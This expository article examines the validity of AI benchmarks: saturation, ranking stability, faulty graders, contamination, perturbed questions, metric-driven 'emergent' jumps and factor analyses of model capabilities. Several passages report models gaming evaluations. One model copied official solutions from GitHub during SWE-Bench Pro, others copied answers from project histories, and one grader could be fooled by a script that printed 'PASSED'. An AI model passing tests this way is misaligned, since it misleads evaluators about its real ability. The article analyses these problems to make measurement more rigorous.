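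saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ *SE*

*SE* is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance, and near 0 when it is large. For a test with *n* questions,

*SE* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ √*n*].

The ordinary formula divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the analysis.

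The choice between √*n* and *n* has a large effect on the index. Suppose the best model scores 95% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions and the fifth best scores 93%. Using √*n* gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points and an index of 0.88, which counts as high saturation. Using *n* gives a standard error of 0.9 points and an index of 0.009, which counts as very low saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. When they varied the settings, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), but only 18% to 48% stayed in the same category out of five. The finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated is therefore less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

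Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were analyzed together. Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula for saturation, which includes the number of questions (*n*). Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

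Saturation is good news if the test is valid, because it means the models have mastered the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers consider essentially solved, with the best methods reaching about 99.87% accuracy. If the test measures its construct poorly, saturation shows only that the models do well on that test.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and regular updates with new questions, but updates may not be a lasting solution. In one kind of dynamic benchmark, people keep adding questions that the latest models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

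### Hardt's defence of flawed benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whose group produced that proof, accepts most of the criticism but still thinks benchmarks have worked. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends this view in a 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

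Statisticians advised researchers to keep test questions private, because people who repeatedly see their scores can tune their systems to the test. Researchers instead published the questions and competed on them for years. Image recognition still improved enormously in the 2010s, with the ImageNet benchmark at the centre of the competition. Hardt's explanation is that the useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, which holds up much better than their scores.

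Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as possible, and trained the best-known ImageNet model architectures on it from scratch. Accuracy was mostly much lower than on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in exactly the same order.

Like the earlier tests of ImageNet models on new photographs, this result supports claims that one model is better than another, but not claims that a model recognises 90% of objects, sees as well as a person or is too weak to be dangerous, because those compare a score with a fixed mark or with people. Salaudeen and Hardt also retrained every design, so their result applies to the designs themselves, whereas the earlier tests used models that were already trained.

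Hardt himself doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. Developers train these models on different material, so a weaker model may score higher because it has had more training relevant to the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they target similar skills. They propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. This is fairer, but the resulting claim is about a model's potential, and most customers use a model without training it further.

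Many language benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on the first two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4. Model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, for a total of 5. Then two more models are added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but gives more influence to tasks where scores vary more.

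Faulty graders can also distort rankings. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because of inadequate tests. Faults change the order when they affect some models more than others. For example, a test that requires an unstated function name favours any model that has seen the original code. On a saturated benchmark, the order of the leaders may be mostly luck. Rankings are therefore least trustworthy when models' scores are close, as in the narrow wins that developers often announce.

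### Rewriting a headline claim

OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A careless headline writer might claim that AI can now do 80% of a software engineer's work. The table applies the eight parts of Bean and colleagues' checklist to that claim.

| Checklist | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | Making a described change to an existing program without breaking it; not design, or working with colleagues and customers |
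| Measure nothing else | No tests that demand unstated details |
| Use representative tasks | An admission that the tasks come from selected projects in four programming languages |
| Acknowledge reused material | A note that people wrote the original descriptions and tests for each other, not for evaluating models |
| Prepare for contamination | A check for memorised or copied solutions |
| Use statistics | 587 of 731 tasks, with a margin of about 2.9 points if the claim extends to new tasks of the same kind |
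| Analyse errors | OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken |
| Justify validity | Evidence that engineers would accept the changes that pass |

Broken tasks can't explain the whole improvement in scores, even if they make up 30% of the benchmark and only 512 tasks are sound. A model that passed 587 tasks in total must have passed at least 368 of the sound ones (72%), and may have passed all of them. By the same calculation, a model with the earlier score of 23.3% passed between 0% and 33% of the sound tasks.

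A better version of the claim would be:

> Model M, run in harness H with one attempt per task, wrote code that passed the tests for 587 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are changes to existing software in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. About 30% of them are broken, so M passed between 72% and 100% of the rest. M had no access to the original solutions, and checks found no sign that it had memorised them.

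M, H and the single attempt are placeholders because OpenAI gives the 80.3% figure without naming the model or describing its set-up. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a way to settle the choice of harness by running every model in the same simple one.

The last sentence of the claim would need evidence of its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. If M did that, its score would partly measure its ability to find existing answers. The new version also doesn't mention software engineers, because none of the figures compares M with one.

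## Which experiments show that a score measures something else?

A claim that a model passed a test without memorising the solutions needs experimental evidence. The usual approach is to change something, such as the specific questions, that shouldn't matter if the score reflects the claimed ability, and see whether the score changes. This works only if the change doesn't also make the test harder, and several well-known experiments are hard to interpret because their changes may have done so.

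### New questions from the same recipe

A model that can solve school word problems should do as well on unpublished problems as on the public ones in GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by building a parallel test called GSM1k. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with large numbers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

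The researchers then checked whether the two tests were equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.

The largest drop on the new test was 8 percentage points, and the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on it at almost every size. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both tests. Since people found the new problems no harder, the drops are good evidence that some GSM8K scores were inflated. But Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems, none of which it could have seen before. The experiment refuted the claim that Phi-2's GSM8K score was its success rate on new problems, but supported the weaker claim that it could solve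 many of them.

The leading models' steady scores don't prove that these models had never seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong model can train on leaked questions and still learn to solve new ones. A steady score supports a claim about new questions of the same kind, but a parallel test shares any flaw in the original test's design.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that tests whether search models can find the same mathematical problem in different words. A language model had written all the rewordings. The researchers trained a small search model on rewordings made with the benchmark's published instructions, and its score on the easiest level rose from 8% to 62%. On problems that had appeared twice in print in the same language, its success rate fell from 62% to 46%. The model had learnt the style of the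 rewordings, so a fresh test written with the same instructions would probably have confirmed the misleading score.

Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this either if they resemble the public ones too closely. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green. Chollet and colleagues point out that this is the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, although the input mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

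### Old questions with the details changed

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers, keeping the solution steps the same. They reported that all 25 models did worse on average, though some only slightly, and that changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names. In another experiment, adding one irrelevant detail to each question cut accuracy by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

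The statistical evidence was weaker than the 5,000 altered questions suggest. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) soon used the paper as a case study to show why better statistical analysis is needed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the main experiment on 20 of the models and treated the results on the 50 versions of each question as related. Only eight models then showed a significant change. For five of those, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

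Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals. This difference explained half of the significant changes. It also makes the agreement between models less impressive, because every model faced the same 100 originals, with their smaller numbers. The new analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small drop.

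Many of the supposedly irrelevant details may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, describes a 2026 rerun of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by close to the same amount as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then removed every question in which a sensible reader might use the added detail, such as the detail that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which could easily be chance.

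This is good evidence that ambiguity caused most of the drop. It is weaker evidence that current models ignore all irrelevant details, because a test of 117 questions can miss a small effect and the filter may have removed some of the details most likely to mislead the models.

Such details mislead people too. In about 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six worked out an answer from the two numbers. They had learnt that the numbers in a school problem are there to be used, and few people would conclude that they could not reason. If people lose as many points as a model when someone alters a question, we learn little from the drop about how the model differs from people.

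### Newer models on altered questions

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the method. A language model turns each problem into a small program that produces variants with new numbers, names and wording, and calculates their answers. The program must also reproduce the original answer. Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the originals and the variants. The control is Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set of problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME mathematics contest.

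| Benchmark | Original problems | New variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely used) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less used) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely used) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, widely used for longer) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

The GSM8K row shows that these models no longer lose accuracy when someone changes the names and numbers in school problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME drops to familiarity with the published problems. They note that the drop was twice as large for the older contest, and that the pattern was similar when two other language models wrote the variants.

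Familiarity is a plausible explanation but probably not the only one. AIME's examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so new numbers may make the problems harder for anyone. The comparison with Beyond-AIME rules this out only if Beyond-AIME's original numbers were equally convenient. The comparison between the two AIME years is better because both contests follow the same conventions, but each has only 30 problems. The published margins of error cover variation between models, not between problems, so a few unusually hard variants could lower all 16 scores.

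A human control group would help separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit strong students who had seen neither version of the problems, and give half of them the originals and half the variants. If students given the 2024 variants also scored 14 points lower than those given the originals, the variants would be harder. If the two groups scored the same, familiarity would be the best explanation. Experts checked the answers to all the AIME variants, but that doesn't show that the variants are as easy as the originals.

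The same uncertainty affects tests of programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 coding tasks before and after small changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The results support a narrower claim about how often these models complete the original tasks. Without programmers' results on both versions, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the tasks becoming harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro still completed 68% of the altered tasks, so it can clearly do a good deal of programming.

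### Leaked questions and answers

A falling score is indirect evidence of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. A model writing out test material that was not in its prompt is more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment that checked for this in four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and official answer.

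Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, in one case including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models.

The recalculated score counts every leaked question as wrong, so it measures dependence on leaked questions rather than ability. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, mostly because of this rule. Since 80% of the questions had leaked, the recalculated score could not have exceeded 20%. These figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and roughly 86% of the others, though some of the others may have leaked without being caught.

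Testers can also look for smaller traces of memorization by hiding part of a test question that the rest doesn't reveal and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated questions. The models still guessed some of the hidden parts of the new questions, perhaps because the questions follow a pattern. Testers therefore need the success rate on new questions as a baseline, or they could mistake good guesses for memorization.

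SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with the faulty tests described in the previous section, had also leaked. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. The model's private reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced the parameter.

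OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. A second model judged how much the three models revealed. For the strongest cases, another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the official solution or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes needed only the task's ID number.

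In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of both the leaks and the faulty tests. It argued that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The examples show that contamination affected several companies, but OpenAI did not publish how much contamination had raised their scores.

A model can also find the answers during the test. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leading model that copied official solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. This experiment is easier to interpret than most because the tasks stay the same.

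A clean result from any of these probes is weak evidence that the test questions did not leak into the training data. A model may have learnt from a leaked question without being able to recite it, or it might recite the question if the prompt were worded differently. Only the developer can search the training data.

### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes a benchmark's official answers are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used its own software and outside experts to examine the benchmark's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported about half, and that the rest depended on interpretation.

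The way the exam's makers chose questions may explain much of this. They accepted only questions on which leading models' answers differed from the official ones. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models can correctly answer 80% of the sound ones, this filter removes 80% of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, so they were unlikely to catch all the faulty ones.

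The exam's makers did their own review and revised their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The revised paper puts the rate of expert disagreement with the official answers in this area at 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule closer to FutureHouse's. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, and neither figure applies to the exam's other subjects. But if between 18% and 29% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 71% to 82% in this area. A much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the official answers, just as solving nearly impossible tasks revealed that GPT-5.2 had seen the solutions.

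Faulty answer keys can also hide ability. After several audits of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. They kept a rewritten instruction only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original, solved the task from the new text and the solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, partly because the instructions now mention requirements that models previously had to guess. The revised benchmark is a fairer test of whether a model can make a described change, but a worse test of whether it can interpret a vague request.

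### Tests with the question removed

A tester can look for shortcuts by removing something that a model should need. In one common language task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence, and a simple program still chose correctly 67% of the time on one popular dataset, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the sentences had often used words such as "nobody" in contradictions, so the program could often infer the answer from the second sentence alone.

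The same method works with pictures. In 2024 Lin Chen and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions about images, without seeing any images, which is well above guessing. The model may have used general knowledge, clues in the answer choices or leaked questions. Whatever the reason, a developer could not cite the full score as evidence that the model understands images. The result doesn't show that the model ignored the images when it had them. Testing that would require comparing its answers with and without them.

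If the score falls to the level of guessing, the tester has ruled out one shortcut. Dan and colleagues ran a similar check on their repaired coding benchmark by submitting no changes, and every task failed. This shows that a program can't pass by doing nothing, as it could on some earlier benchmarks, but there are other ways to cheat. Under the original grading system, for example, a program could pass without editing source code by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED".

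### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A scoring rule can create a misleading pattern even when every question is sound. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and small ones lack. They defined these as abilities that nobody could have predicted from the small models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

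In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. As Mirzadeh and colleagues summarise the argument, the chance of a fully correct answer falls exponentially with the number of parts that must be right. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right in only 0.1% of its answers. At 80% per digit the figure is 11%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden leap under exact match, which gives no credit for near misses.

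Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how far they were from the correct ones. Under this score, the models improved smoothly with size. The answers had not changed, so the scoring rule had produced the earlier jump in scores. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit.

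Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. Both sides can be right, because models above a certain size may suddenly become useful for long sums even if the underlying skill grew gradually. The experiment refutes only the inference from a jump in the score to a jump in the skill, and it doesn't show that every reported jump would disappear under another metric. Exact match is the better measure for an accountant, but a researcher who wants warning of what the next model will do should also track partial credit, because a model that gets 80% of the digits right may be close to getting whole answers right even while its exact-match score is low.

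## Do benchmark scores reflect many capabilities or one?

Partial credit can show that a model is getting better at long sums, but not whether it has a separate arithmetic ability or is getting better at everything. People who say that a model "reasons" well usually mean an ability distinct from knowing facts or writing fluently. If they are right, scores on different reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other, across many models, than with scores on other tests. If scores on a logic test correlate as strongly with scores on a geography trivia test as with those on another logic test, a high score on it is no evidence of reasoning in particular.

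### A worked example

Researchers check such predictions with factor analysis. They look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why scores on a set of tests correlate. The correlations below come from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which compared 591 models.

| | Algebra and statistics | European history | US history |
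|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Algebra and statistics | | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| European history | | | 0.97 |

If a single factor explained the correlations among all four tests, the correlation between any two would equal the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Loadings of 0.83 for GSM8K, 0.97 for algebra and statistics, 0.83 for European history and 0.81 for US history reproduce five of the six correlations to within 0.01. For GSM8K and US history, for example, 0.83 × 0.81 = 0.67. But the loadings also predict a correlation of 0.67 between the two history tests, and the actual correlation is 0.97, so the history tests must share something that the mathematics tests lack.

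One solution is to keep the general factor and add a smaller one that affects only the history tests. Another is to drop the general factor and assume one factor for mathematics and one for history, which correlate at 0.83. Both fit the table equally well, so we can't determine from these correlations whether models have one general ability plus a smaller one specific to history tests, or two correlated abilities.

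The calculation also doesn't show what the factors represent. Both history tests come from the same collection and consist of questions about long passages, so the extra factor could be historical knowledge, reading skill, or exposure to leaked questions.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. GSM8K's loading of 0.83 corresponds to 69%. Researchers often report a factor's share of the common variance, which excludes variation specific to any one test.

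### Looking for a reasoning factor

Ilić and Gignac used twelve tests, and every pair correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. They expected a general factor and four narrower abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. That model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge fitted acceptably, but only after they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the total variation in scores.

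Ilić and Gignac chose three tests of reasoning, two of them mathematical. In the third, HellaSwag, a model picks the sentence that most plausibly continues a description of an everyday scene. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematical tests, but at 0.95 with a test they had classified as reading. This is poor evidence for a separate reasoning ability, though it may reflect the tests more than the models. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their reasoning tests were acceptable at best and included none of the pattern puzzles that psychologists prefer. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only what the models have learnt.

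In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together they explained 82% of the variation in scores.

The label of the "reasoning" factor is questionable. The tasks most closely tied to it included a test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, while two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly related to it. Two closely related OpenAI models scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the factor, and no other model scored above about 1.0, so the factor may largely describe how those two differ from the other models. The fit was also poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, although a second statistical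 method produced similar groups of tasks.

The study's better evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling. If every test measured the same ability, tuned models should not score higher on some tests and lower on others.

### Taking model size into account

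A general factor could simply reflect differences in model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tests, but far from all of it.

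An ordinary factor analysis with five factors gave the first one 72% of the common variance, and that factor rose with model size. Kearns thinks such a factor mistakes size for a capability, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to avoid this. In an ordinary analysis,

score = loadings × factors + error.

The structured model keeps this equation but adds another for each factor:

factor = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder.

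Size therefore affects scores through the factors, but two models of the same size can still have different abilities. Kearns also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, because they start near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%.

In this model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so no single factor dominated. Kearns also ran a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the shares were nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

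The three factors don't match the everyday idea of reasoning very well. Logical deduction falls mainly under the same factor as detecting sarcasm, while keeping track of objects that people swap falls under another. Kearns also tested the factors by hiding each set of questions in turn and using the factors to predict the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't separate ability from measurement error, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

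Even if the general factor reflected only model size, the abilities would still be real. Fifteen-year-olds beat five-year-olds at both arithmetic and vocabulary, mostly because they are older. Correcting for age helps a psychologist find out whether the two abilities are distinct among children of the same age, but it doesn't change what the older children can do.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something extra?

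Developers increasingly advertise scores on benchmarks that imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that general test scores miss. Zhu used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard made on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks were economic, covering professional tasks, command-line work, banking procedures and customer service with tools.

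Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their pass marks 59 minutes before copying the leaderboard, according to the file records. One hypothesis had two parts.

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor has more than 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variation in that factor | 50.5% | Supported |
| Correcting for release date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
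| After that correction, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor in total | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than a single index | Squared error lower by 0.037 | Supported, with linear methods |

Zhu used release date because developers rarely publish the size of their leading models. The fall missed the 15-point mark by 0.1 points, which means little because the margin of error ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu had originally planned to use one row for each model, not one for each configuration, and on that basis the fall was 24.1 points, which clearly passes. Zhu kept the configurations as the main analysis and reported the failure. Zhu acknowledges that the 15-point mark came from misreading Kearns's 72% and 41% as the effect of correcting for size.

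Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than the corresponding factor in 95% of random data sets of the same size. In the uncorrected data, the first factor explained as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. The second explained less than one benchmark's worth and needed about 1.6 to pass, so Zhu kept only the first. The corrected data also supported one factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did a broad test of knowledge.

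To test the final hypothesis, Zhu hid the scores on each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the margin of error on the overall gain excluded zero.

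That result depends on the prediction method. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights on its inputs small, and another linear method gave almost the same figure. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. With these, using three factors increased the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23, several times the size of the gain. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the single average, and 96 configurations is little data for them, so there is some reason to prefer the linear result. But the plan had not named a method, so this success is less convincing than it would be if every choice had been fixed beforehand.

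The two findings about economic benchmarks are compatible, because a pattern can be too weak to stand out from random data and still improve a forecast slightly. But the forecast doesn't show a special economic ability, because the three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. Also, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Hiding all four together would be a better test of whether they add anything.

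### What a single index can tell us

If scores on most benchmarks rise together, one number can reasonably summarise them. Artificial Analysis publishes an "Intelligence Index", and Zhu describes a 2025 project by Ho and colleagues that used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale.

Zhu's figures show that such an index is useful for comparing models broadly but less useful for predicting performance on one kind of work. The average of the other benchmarks typically missed a model's economic score by 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the median model and one that outscores 68% of models.

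When a leaderboard ranks models released many months apart, the order mostly reflects which models are newer. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month learns more from their scores on individual benchmarks than from their overall ranking.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The table includes another 2026 study, by Maimon and colleagues, as Zhu summarises it.

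| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. On Zhu's data, the comparison with random numbers indicated one factor, while another standard criterion indicated four. The choice of tests also matters, because a study without tests of vision or memory cannot find a factor for them.

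The strength of the general factor depends heavily on the range of models sampled. A small model from 2020 does worse than a leading model from 2026 at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both kinds will produce a strong general factor. Among the best models of a single month, one may be better at programming and another at writing, so the general factor will probably be weaker.

Another problem is that many open models are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 85% of them for this reason, but got similar results when they removed fewer. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results.

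However many factors an analysis of benchmark scores finds, they describe differences between models and need not correspond to anything inside a single model. Expensive cars tend to have faster engines, softer seats and better speakers, so a factor analysis of cars would find a strong general factor. That factor would reflect how much the manufacturer spent on each car, not a component that the engine, seats and speakers share. Language models could likewise have separate mechanisms for algebra and history that both improve when a developer spends more on training.

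### Rating the tasks instead

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) begin by rating what each question demands, rather than extracting factors from scores. They object that factors are hard to interpret and depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. *Nature* published their method in 2026.

Of the 18 scales, 11 cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, 5 cover branches of knowledge, and 2 cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, though the current instructions group all levels from 5 upwards together. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and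 level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model used the written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with people's. They then tested 15 language models and plotted how often each succeeded as the demand on a scale increased. These curves give each model an ability level on every scale. In one illustration, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

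Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict success from a question's demand levels. It predicted results on individual questions better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. A factor analysis of overall scores cannot predict which questions within a benchmark a model will get wrong.

The profiles also suggest that size and training affect some abilities differently. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at understanding other minds. Many benchmarks required abilities their designers hadn't claimed to test, or lacked questions across the full range of difficulty for the ability they were meant to test.

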